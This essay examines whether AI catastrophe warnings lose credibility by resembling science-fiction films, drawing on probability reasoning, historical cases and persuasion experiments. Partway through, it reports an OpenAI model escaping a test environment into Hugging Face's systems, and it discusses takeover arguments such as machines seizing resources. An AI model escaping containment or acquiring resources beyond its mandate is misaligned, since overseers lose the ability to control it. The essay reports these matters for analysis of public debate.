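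The films should make this listener very slightly more worried. The numbers are invented, but they must be close together if, as the critic assumes, entertainment value alone decides what gets filmed. Real and imaginary dangers would then have about the same chance of reaching the screen, so the existence of a film would barely change the probability that the danger is real.

Resemblance to a film plot is evidence against a danger only if imaginary dangers are more likely than real ones to appear in films. Perhaps they are, since reality is often dull. If a real danger had a 40% chance of appearing in films and an imaginary one had an 80% chance, the resemblance would lower the listener's estimate from 5% to about 2.6%, which is still far too high to dismiss. The estimate would fall from 5% to one in a million only if imaginary dangers were more than 50,000 times as likely as real ones to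 appear in films.

Resemblance to a film plot is better evidence against particular details of a forecast than against the risk itself. Philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that hardly any films show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors. Sudden extinction wouldn't be much fun to watch, so screenwriters write a long struggle that either side could win, whatever the facts suggest. If a forecast includes years of battles between human soldiers and robots, a reader therefore has some reason to suspect that the battles came from the cinema, but that reason doesn't apply to the claim that AI could kill people.

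### When films explain why the experts are worried

A stronger version of the objection concerns the people giving the warning. Most listeners can't assess the technical arguments, so they take informed people's worry as evidence. If that worry comes from the films those people grew up with, it is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous.

Suppose the same listener starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and experts would warn about a real danger 80% of the time and an imaginary one 20% of the time. A warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real, so it multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 19, or about 17%. Now suppose films have frightened the experts enough that they would warn about a real danger 90% of the time and an imaginary one 60% of the time. The warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the listener ends up at about 7%.

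The difference between 17% and 7% matters, and it grows with the number of experts. Two independent warnings, each of which multiplies the odds by 4, would raise the listener's estimate from 5% to about 46%. If the second expert only repeats what both experts absorbed from the same film, the second warning adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 17% at most. A letter with hundreds of signatures would be much weaker evidence than it looks if most of the signatories got their fear from James Cameron's films.

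Even in this version, however, the film never lowers the listener's estimate below the 5% they started with, because it only weakens a reason for believing. The film is also irrelevant to an argument that the listener can check. Wiener's point about war games depends on whether its steps are sound, whatever he had been reading.

The critic also has to show that films made researchers more afraid. It isn't enough that many AI researchers love science fiction, because films could have drawn them into the field and the evidence worried them later. A useful study would compare researchers who know the same technical facts but consumed different amounts of science fiction when young, and see whether the fans are more afraid. Franzen, who grew up on the genre and isn't worried, is one data point against the critic. Science fiction can also reassure people, and the critic should equally discount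 the view of an engineer who expects friendly robots because of Isaac Asimov.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, has made some of the best arguments against reasoning from films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

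Unlike a forecaster, who can spread probability over many outcomes, a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien spacecraft, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Because novelists can't leave such things uncertain, every story is full of details that nobody has any evidence for.

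He also objects to starting from a film and asking whether it will come true. In his example, the proposition that AIs will put people into capsules as in *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to specify. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so this proposition is one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. Narrowing these down to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and a little more would settle the matter. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to identify which possibilities are worth considering, and someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

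Yudkowsky thinks people treat *The Terminator* as a historical case from somewhere else, though they don't usually believe that it happened here. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But if he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they reply that this led to nuclear war in the film, as if citing a war on Alpha Centauri. He has made the same mistake himself. In one discussion, somebody cited a character in a novel by Vinge as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. Vinge's choice might reflect his honest forecast, which would deserve the weight of one informed person's opinion, or he might have needed a weaker character for the plot.

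Films are not evidence for either side. A believer who says that everyone has seen how this ends is generalising from fiction, and so is a sceptic who concludes that AI is safe because a metal skeleton with red eyes seems ridiculous. The sceptic has judged a screenwriter's invention rather than the systems that companies are building. Serious AI catastrophe scenarios share a limitation with films. Even if every step comes from research, the writer has to choose one path and can't write "I don't know" halfway through.

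### H. G. Wells and the atomic bomb

Defenders of strange-sounding warnings often mention H. G. Wells, who described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, according to PIR Center's *«The World Set Free» Review* (2023). In 1933 the leading nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard was thinking about that remark on a walk through London when he realised that each split atom might release particles that split more atoms, creating a nuclear chain reaction.

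According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Szilard had regarded H.G. Wells's novel as mere fiction. He changed his mind when he saw a mechanism, the nuclear chain reaction, and the novel then helped him see what it could lead to. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) explained that he didn't want his patent on the chain reaction to become public because he knew what it would mean, and he knew this "because I had read H.G. Wells". He thought "H.G. Wells, here we come!" when he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split.

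The case shows that a danger from a novel can be real, but not that such dangers often are. Wells also wrote about invaders from Mars, a time machine and a man who makes himself invisible, and nobody cites those stories as examples of foresight. To learn how often fiction gets dangers right, somebody would have to list the dangers in, say, every scientific romance published between 1890 and 1914, and count how many had become real a century later.

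Wells was also less of an outsider than the anecdote suggests. He dedicated the novel to a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged that long passages drew on it. He took the general danger from a scientist and got it right, but he made up the rest, including bombs that airmen drop by hand and that keep exploding for weeks.

### The critics who blame fiction

Philip Ball's two essays from autumn 2026 make a more careful criticism than "that's just a film". He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. In *Prospect*, he complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and, in doing so, has exploited a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. In his view, companies tell the public that their product is dangerous because it is the work of geniuses, and journalists who grew up with the stories don't ask how anyone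 knows this.

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to an incident in which an OpenAI model had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Ball was right to want the interviewer to reply, "so that's it?" Many steps separate a security breach from the end of humanity, and Coxon should have explained some of them. But that would have meant telling an AI catastrophe story, which would have sounded even more like a film. Krueger's list includes both the complaint that people who give warnings have no concrete account of how it would happen and the complaint that the accounts they give are science fiction.

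The industry can't have invented the fear, because Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote. Ball's own examples of earlier alarm include Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. The companies' influence could explain why the warning got so much attention in September 2026, but that wouldn't tell us whether it is true.

Ball also objects to reports that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", a phrase that presents a company's carelessness as villainy. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet by mistake. The operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a good reason to describe the incident differently, but it is weaker as reassurance, because inattentive operators were a large part of what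 worried Wiener, who wrote that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that writers such as Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke inspired several generations of engineers, and that the appeal of their work can make an untested idea seem established. He writes that fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because its writers are creating drama for a popular audience. Yudkowsky would agree with nearly all of this. But Grba attributes the central idea, runaway AI, to researchers. He credits the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, and then Good.

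Grba's best objections don't depend on fiction. He argues that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise, and that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Those who believe in the danger usually answer that a machine could seize resources without having domination as its purpose, because resources help with nearly any goal. Grba also argues that nobody can calibrate a forecast of a unique event against past cases. This objection is fair, but it applies as much to an estimate of zero as to one of 10%.

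The strongest scholarly evidence for the objection is in a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who searched two academic databases in September 2024 and closely read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, energy or politics that advanced AI would depend on. Many tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, often without evidence that machines could. One paper described AI developing motives as it became aware of its own mortality.

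That looks a lot like Skynet. The danger Wiener described doesn't require self-awareness, since neither the checkers program nor the bottle factory has any. So when self-awareness appears in a paper without an argument, a reader may reasonably wonder where the idea came from. Films are one possible source, although philosophers have long argued about machine minds too. The review covers only part of the case for the danger, since Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and their search came before the incidents of 2026. They recommend starting from well-supported premises and tying each speculation back to evidence. A warning that resembles a film plot could still meet that standard.

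## Experiments on fiction labels and science-fiction settings

Since the 1990s, persuasion researchers have repeatedly tested whether labeling a story as fiction changes what readers believe afterwards, and the label usually makes little difference. If people believe a warning less because it resembles fiction, an explicit label should reduce belief even more. Other experiments have moved a story into a science-fiction setting, or asked people to imagine an event and then say how likely it was. None of these experiments used a catastrophe story that its author offered as a serious forecast, so they apply to AI catastrophe stories only by analogy.

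### Why invented stories can seem realistic

Perceived realism, the sense that a story's events could happen and fit the facts, can be high even when people know the story is invented. Busselle and Bilandzic (2008) explain this in *Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* by arguing that audiences don't mind invention but object to two faults. A story lacks external realism if its events don't match how the real world works, and it lacks narrative realism if it contradicts itself or leaves things unexplained.

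Busselle and Bilandzic argue that readers follow a plot by building a mental model of the setting, the characters and the events so far, and fitting each new piece of information into it. Readers assume that the story's world works like the real one unless the author tells them otherwise. In one example, a police officer in a park in 1960s East Berlin finds an old woman standing over a corpse. If the officer answers a mobile phone, readers stop following the story to wonder why the detail doesn't fit. The author could explain the phone by revealing that the officer works for a secret agency with technology decades ahead of its time.

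Knowing that the officer is imaginary doesn't interrupt readers in this way. They note it at the start and then hardly use it, because it has no bearing on who killed the man in the park. Busselle and Bilandzic also draw on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people accept a statement as they understand it and need extra effort to then reject it. When Gilbert's team interrupted people before they could make that effort, those people mistook false statements for true ones more often than they mistook true statements for false ones.

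In this theory, the standard of realism depends on the genre. Viewers accept Yoda with a light saber, even though light sabers don't exist, but he would seem wrong with a handgun. A science-fiction film doesn't need to explain a machine that suddenly becomes self-aware, but readers of a policy forecast would presumably want an explanation.

People can also remember, when prompted, that a story is invented. Busselle and Bilandzic suggest that viewers might do this as a defence when a horror film upsets them too much. Some people who say "that's just a movie plot" about AI might be calming themselves in the same way, but the article doesn't test this. It builds a theory from other people's experiments and ends with predictions rather than results.

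Later researchers divided perceived realism more finely. Cho, Shen and Wilson (2014), in *Perceived Realism*, asked people about messages on three topics and found five components:

- plausibility, or whether the events could happen
- typicality, or whether they are the kind of thing that usually happens
- factuality, or whether they match real events
- narrative consistency
- perceptual quality, or how convincing the presentation looks and sounds

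In *Perceived Realism*, stories that seemed plausible involved people emotionally, and stories that seemed typical made them identify with the characters, but neither component had both effects. Consistency and perceptual quality were associated with a better opinion of the message. An AI catastrophe can't be typical, since none has happened. If these results carry over to AI catastrophe stories, readers would struggle to identify with the characters, but the story could still move them if they found it plausible.

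### Transportation

Transportation is the degree to which a reader or viewer is absorbed in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the events of the story. They thought it persuades people differently from argument, because absorbed readers temporarily lose touch with the knowledge and opinions they would use to test an argument.

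Green and Brock measured how absorbed readers were in a story with 15 statements, such as "I could picture myself in the scene". Readers rated each from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 15 to 105. The main text was "Murder at the Mall", adapted from a true account in a bestseller about how people die. In it, a little girl goes to a shopping mall with her older sister, and a psychiatric patient stabs her to death. Green and Brock also wrote a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles gives the girl a fit of giggles. The average score was 74 for the murder story and 62 for the clown version.

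Readers who were more absorbed in the murder story held beliefs closer to those it implied. For instance, they thought stabbings were more common and were more inclined to restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients. When Green and Brock asked readers to circle every "false note" in the text, the more absorbed half circled about 4 each and the less absorbed half more than 10.

These are correlations, and people who already fear psychiatric patients might find the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this by asking 50 people for their beliefs several weeks before they read it, and the earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed they became. In their fourth experiment, they used a different story, about a boy and his dog on an ice floe, and told some readers to look for difficult words. These readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs afterward were less like those in the story.

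Green and Appel (2024), reviewing the research since then, still list lower resistance to persuasion among the possible effects of transportation. But using a story has a less reliable effect than the theory suggests. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) compared three samples of people who had seen the same messages and answered the same questions. The stories' effects on absorption and counterarguing differed between the samples in size and even in direction. A campaigner who turns an argument into a story can't assume that readers will stop raising objections.

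### The same story as fact, fiction or fake

Green and Brock also used "Murder at the Mall" to test labels. In the first experiment, 97 students read it either as a report from an Ohio newspaper or as a short story from a fiction magazine, with a note that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The researchers printed the label in bold and laid out the pages to look like the supposed source. Students who thought they were reading fiction were as absorbed as those who thought they were reading news, and their beliefs about violence, psychiatric patients and justice were no different. Two further experiments, with 69 and 274 students, gave the same overall result. In the larger one, the researchers told some students that the story was a doctor's dream, reported at a conference on dreams, and this had no reliable effect either.

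In each of the three experiments, about a third of the students couldn't correctly say afterwards whether the story was meant to be true. This weakens the results, because a label can't have much effect on readers who have forgotten it. Among those who remembered, the results were mixed. In the first experiment, fiction readers gave slightly higher estimates of violence than newspaper readers. In the second, newspaper readers were more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients, scoring about 96 out of 120 against 85 for fiction readers. The third produced a similar gap, 98 against 89, which just missed statistical significance.

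Those gaps of about 10 points aren't trivial, since more and less absorbed readers differed by only about 3 points on that question in the same two experiments. But students who remember a label may differ from those who forget it, so comparing only the ones who remembered loses part of the benefit of random assignment. Green and Brock tried to solve this problem in their fourth experiment, with 258 students, by making readers confirm before they started that they understood where the story came from. They concluded from all four experiments that labels generally changed neither absorption nor beliefs.

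Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, first checked whether such labels mean anything to ordinary readers. They asked 135 students what they would expect from a news story, a fictional story and a "fake" one, an untrue story intended to deceive. The students rated news above 4 out of 5 on trustworthiness and usefulness, fiction at about 3 and fakes at about 2. They also expected fiction to absorb them most.

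Appel and Maleckar then gave 186 adults from a British online panel either a shortened "Murder at the Mall", under one of the three labels, or an unrelated story by the same author. Everyone then rated how dangerous psychiatric patients are. The effect size, d, is the difference in average rating between those who read "Murder at the Mall" and those who read the unrelated story, measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

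| Label on the story | Readers | Average belief in the danger (1 to 7) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 40 | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Fake | 40 | 4.46 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 | none |

Fiction had a slightly larger effect than non-fiction, but the difference was well within chance. The experiment had too few readers to show that the two labels are equivalent. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from a 0.6-point advantage for fiction to a 0.3-point advantage for non-fiction. The story itself moved beliefs by about 1 point, so a fiction label could have reduced its effect by up to a third without the experiment detecting it.

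The fake label matters more for AI catastrophe stories than the fiction label, because critics who call a warning science fiction usually mean that somebody made it up and is presenting it as true. That is close to Appel and Maleckar's definition of a fake. When labeled as fake, the story lost nearly half of the effect it had as fiction, it seems partly because readers became less absorbed. It still noticeably shifted the beliefs of people who had been told beforehand that it was false.

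The loss of persuasiveness also depended on how much readers enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The version labelled fake was less persuasive than the one labelled non-fiction among people high in this trait, but the two labels made no significant difference among people low in it. An accusation of fabrication may therefore do the most harm with the careful readers whom AI researchers and officials would most like to convince.

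Pooled studies give mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fictional. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants. Exposure to a story correlated with beliefs that matched it at r = 0.17 (equivalent to a d of about 0.35), so most stories are much less persuasive than "Murder at the Mall". According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, the meta-analysis found that non-fiction changed beliefs but fiction didn't do so reliably, while fiction changed attitudes but non-fiction didn't do so reliably. That pattern is hard to explain, and the stories in different studies differed in much more than their labels.

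A factual label can even make readers more wary. Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, gave 392 students a speech arguing for a position they disagreed with, and described the speech as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Students seemed to examine the arguments more critically when they thought the speech was real, though it persuaded them about equally under either label. In *Amazing but true*, by contrast, readers preferred stories labelled as non-fiction and seemed to rely more on factual stories when revising their ideas about reality.

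On average, then, a fiction label reduces belief change little if at all, though it may reduce it among readers who notice and remember the label. But these experiments tested something easier than belief in a forecast. Readers of "Murder at the Mall" had only to pick up a general idea about psychiatric patients, which an invented murder can convey as well as a real one. They didn't have to believe that Katie, the girl in the story, would die. A reader of an AI catastrophe story has to decide whether events like those in the story will ever happen. The experiments didn't test stories labeled as forecasts, which are neither records of the past nor admitted inventions.

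### What a science-fiction setting does to a story

Most AI catastrophe stories don't carry a fiction label, but readers recognise science fiction by its robots and talking computers. In *The genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2017) tested how such a setting affects readers. They wrote two versions of a story, one set in the present day and the other in a science-fiction world. They presented each version with or without sentences explaining what the characters were thinking.

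Readers of the science-fiction version thought it had less literary merit. They made less effort to work out what the characters were thinking or feeling and understood the text less well. The explanations improved comprehension in both settings but didn't close the gap. In a second experiment, Gavaler and Johnson looked at how readers worked out the plot and the rules of the story's world. According to OnFiction's *The Lowbrow Status of Science Fiction* (2018), science-fiction readers put more effort than the other readers into understanding the world and as much into the plot, but understood both less well.

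If robots in a story make people read carelessly, readers of AI takeover scenarios may miss the argument those scenarios are meant to make. The researchers thought the setting had triggered expectations that lowered both readers' effort and the ratings.

In their next experiment, reported in *The literary genre effect* (Gavaler and Johnson, 2020), 204 readers saw one of two stories that differed by one word, "daughter" in the realistic version and "robot" in the other. The researchers also told readers beforehand that the story had either high or low literary merit. This time, readers of the two versions gave similar ratings of merit, understood the story equally well and tried equally hard to follow the characters and the plot.

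The results most likely differ because the 2017 versions differed in more than genre. Moving a story into another world changes many details, and readers have to learn what the unfamiliar ones mean. That could lower their comprehension scores even without any prejudice against science fiction. When Gavaler and Johnson kept everything else the same, the drop in scores disappeared. However, a single robot might be too weak a cue to trigger the prejudice, and with roughly 100 readers per version, that experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

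In both studies, readers of the robot story put more effort into working out what kind of world it was set in. Those who put in the most effort were also the most engaged, intellectually and emotionally. Readers would need less of this effort for a scenario set two years from now, in offices and data centres, than for one set among machine armies. But Gavaler and Johnson were studying literature and didn't ask whether anyone believed the story could come true, which is a separate question because a reader can think a story is badly written and still think its prediction is correct.

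### When imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Other experiments suggest that a vivid scenario can make people think an event is more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People tended to give a better chance to the candidate whose victory they had imagined, even though they had learned nothing new about the election. In his 1978 report, Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, since an outcome that people have just pictured comes to mind more easily.

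Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that imagining can also have the reverse effect. They told students that an illness, which the researchers had invented, was spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read about symptoms that were harder to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. In each group, some students only read the description, while others also imagined catching the illness and living with it for three weeks.

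Students who imagined the headaches and muscle aches thought themselves more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the inflamed liver had the opposite effect, apparently because students took their difficulty in picturing the illness as a sign that it wouldn't happen.

This supports the hypothesis that films help campaigners. "Loss of human control over advanced AI systems" is hard to picture, like an inflamed liver, and someone who tries and fails to imagine it may become less worried. A person who has seen *The Terminator* has some images to use, but they are of metal skeletons and may not make it easier to imagine companies gradually handing decisions to software. The experiments also used elections and illnesses, which are ordinary events, so neither shows that picturing something unprecedented makes it seem likely. A reader who can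 picture an AI catastrophe only by remembering a film may also remember that the film was fiction.

### Personalised scenarios and the As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about a future risk as if it had happened to them. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The system writes an opening that fits those answers, predicts how the event would affect that person and turns the predictions into a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

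In Ashkinaze and colleagues' first experiment, participants used the system to write about having to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the US government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, they wrote about a day when a cyberattack had disabled satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read an expert's story on the same subject and people who used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the risk felt and how strongly people supported policies against it. The differences below are in standard deviations.

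| Advantage of the As-If Machine | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks felt much closer afterward, by nearly the same amount, but only the satellite story substantially changed views on policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the first experiment, the effect on policy views came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. If this explanation is right, scenarios about AI should persuade less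 as the subject becomes more familiar and more political. But the researchers didn't vary how settled people's opinions were, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

Feeling that a threat is close is also different from believing it is likely. The main questions were about whether people could imagine the effects on their own lives and whether the issue felt relevant to them. None was about how probable a satellite attack was. Someone could finish the exercise with a vivid sense of life without card payments but not change their estimate of how likely it is. The researchers also measured everything immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last.

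Making the story personal had drawbacks for some participants. In the first experiment, about 13% of the substantive complaints came from people who were so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of science funding as a policy. In the second, 17% said that the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how any policy could prevent it. Butterick made a similar complaint about AI catastrophe scenarios.

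The finding most relevant to AI catastrophe stories is that an exact number can make a story more concrete but also give readers a specific claim to reject. The 14-month wait was the second most common thing that participants praised in the first experiment, and also the second most common thing they complained about. It helped some participants picture what a funding cut would mean. Others thought that nobody with a serious illness would wait so long, or accepted the wait but didn't believe that funding cuts would cause it.

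The same should be true of a scenario in which an AI escapes in a particular month and designs a particular virus. A reader who finds the virus implausible may reject the whole warning, even though the danger doesn't depend on it. Leaving out the virus would avoid this problem but make the event harder to imagine, and Sherman's students judged an event less likely when they had trouble imagining it.

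In the satellite experiment, some participants objected to the scale of the whole event rather than to any one detail. One called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Implausibility was the most common complaint, accounting for 29 of the 78 substantive negative comments. Such complaints were more frequent than in the science funding experiment, but the satellite stories changed people's views on policy far more. A scenario can evidently seem overdone to some readers and still persuade people on average.

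## Experiments with Terminator references and AI risk messages

The main experiments on fiction labels used a story about a murder. A smaller group of studies looked at robots and AI, and in some of them researchers deliberately reminded people of *The Terminator*. The oldest of these studies are about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots".

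When the campaign began in 2013, people made opposite predictions about the effect of its name. Critics such as Gregory McNeal, writing in *Forbes*, called it a scare tactic. If they were right, people who hear "killer robots" should oppose the weapons more than people who hear a neutral term. Others thought the name sounded like a comic book and would make a serious subject easy to belittle, so people who hear it should oppose the weapons less. The second prediction resembles the psychological claim that people believe AI warnings less when they sound like fiction.

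Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested both predictions that year in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. The first question was about letting machines choose targets. Half the respondents read a version in dry military language that referred to weapons, and the other half read a version about "lethal robots". In a second question, she asked half the sample about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and the other half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

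The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most people opposed the weapons and supported a ban campaign under either wording, and nearly 40% strongly opposed the weapons. With 500 people in each half of the sample, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points, so the test rules out a large effect of the wording but not one of 3 or 4 points.

Both predictions probably failed because people learned so much from the questions themselves. Someone who has just read that a machine will decide whom to kill already knows the frightening part, so the word "robot" adds little to it, and a silly name can't do much to make it seem trivial. Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because killer robots are scary. The name may also have frightened some people and amused others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

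In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, Carpenter reported that opposition to the weapons was strongest among the highly educated, the well informed and the military, who are not an obvious audience for scaremongering.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz replied to Carpenter that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. More recent work, such as *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, also starts from the finding that Americans' support depends on the context. A reason to want the weapons seems to affect people's opinions more than the name does.

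### Reminding people of the films

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then looked at the films themselves. Ed Finn, who thinks AI has always been a science-fictional idea, had argued in *The New York Times* that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about the technology. Young and Carpenter answered him on the political science site Good Authority with the results of an experiment they published in 2018.

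Researchers showed 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television shows, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half saw the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, and half saw it afterwards. If thinking about fictional killer robots changes people's opinions, the two halves should have answered those questions differently.

On average, Terminator references made no difference. The phrase "killer robots" made no difference either, but this finding may not independently confirm Carpenter's earlier result, since both analyses used responses from 1,000 Americans and may have drawn on the same survey.

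Young and Carpenter did find a difference among fans. People who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if they had seen the list first. This happened only with the most devoted viewers. (Young and Carpenter counted themselves and Finn among the fans whom such films might influence.)

The first part of that finding is a correlation, which could arise because people who already distrust machines enjoy films about machines going wrong. The second part is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common, so it needs repeating.

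Reminding fans of the films made them more opposed to the weapons. If this result holds up, it counts against the psychological claim that people dismiss a warning when they notice that it resembles a film plot. Fans are the people most likely to notice the resemblance, so if the claim were true, the reminder should have made them less opposed.

The experiment doesn't test the social claim, because respondents answered an anonymous survey and didn't have to face colleagues afterwards. Opposing a technology is also different from believing a forecast, since a person could want a ban on killer robots and still think that nobody will ever build one.

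### Skynet next to a warning

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing the objection in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, which put a picture of Skynet beside a warning about human extinction. In March 2020, they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read what the researchers called the "Pandora's box" text, which said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both messages, and a fourth read neither.

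Each person also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking real robots, or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous AI from the *Avengers* films). Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

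The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. The texts had a small effect, with average support of 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. But the effect of a picture depended on the text beside it. Of the 16 combinations, support was lowest (2.22) when pictures of Skynet and Ultron appeared with the text saying that AI could end humanity, and highest (2.70) when pictures of Alexa and Siri appeared with the hopeful text.

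The low score suggests that the villains reinforced the warning. If a resemblance to films had undermined it, people who saw Skynet next to the warning should have been more relaxed about AI than people who read the warning without Skynet. Bingaman and colleagues think people may not have known what to conclude from a picture of Skynet until they read a sentence stating the conclusion.

This evidence is only suggestive. About 120 people saw each combination of text and picture, and the statistically significant result was for the whole pattern of combinations, not for the comparison between the warning with Skynet and the warning without it. The researchers also measured support for AI, not belief that it could end humanity. They ran the survey more than two years before ChatGPT, when many people had little experience of AI beyond voice assistants. People who use a chatbot every day may react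 differently to a picture of a metal skeleton.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

The same survey, reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction was mentioned by 11%, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named the Terminator or Skynet. Far more gave answers such as "robots" or "computers", and 13% mentioned a danger, such as surveillance, job losses or AI taking over the world.

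People who mentioned a danger supported AI less than others. Support among people who mentioned science fiction didn't differ noticeably from the rest, after the researchers allowed for factors such as age, education and politics. Those who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to mention it but no more likely to mention a danger. For most of these people, thinking of films seems to have been separate from worrying about AI.

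The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, so they could check something a single survey could not: whether viewing habits in March predicted how opinions changed by the autumn. Science-fiction viewing alone did not predict these changes. Frequent viewers who also followed technology news became somewhat more favourable to AI, while frequent viewers who often talked about technology with friends and family became somewhat less favourable. These two combined effects, together with a similar one for news and conversation, explained less than 1% of the differences in people's later opinions.

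Later work did link watching science fiction to views of AI, both positive and negative. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI programs that make pictures. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more likely to believe that the programs would take jobs. Perhaps science fiction makes both the benefits and the harms of a technology easier to imagine, or perhaps people who expect technology to change the world like stories in which it does.

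### Watching a whole film

Researchers can separate these explanations by choosing which film people watch. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who makes friends with his robot carer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine, and has no robots. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

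Afterwards, students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a humanoid care robot might do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. But their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher on average, a difference well within chance.

Appel and colleagues argue that the film nevertheless had an indirect effect. It raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with a score 0.38 points higher on a scale of how well care robots fitted the student's principles and self-image, and each point on that scale was associated with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.30 points of extra willingness. The experiment establishes only the first number. The other two are correlations among the students, and people who already liked the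 idea of a robot carer may have found it easier to relate to.

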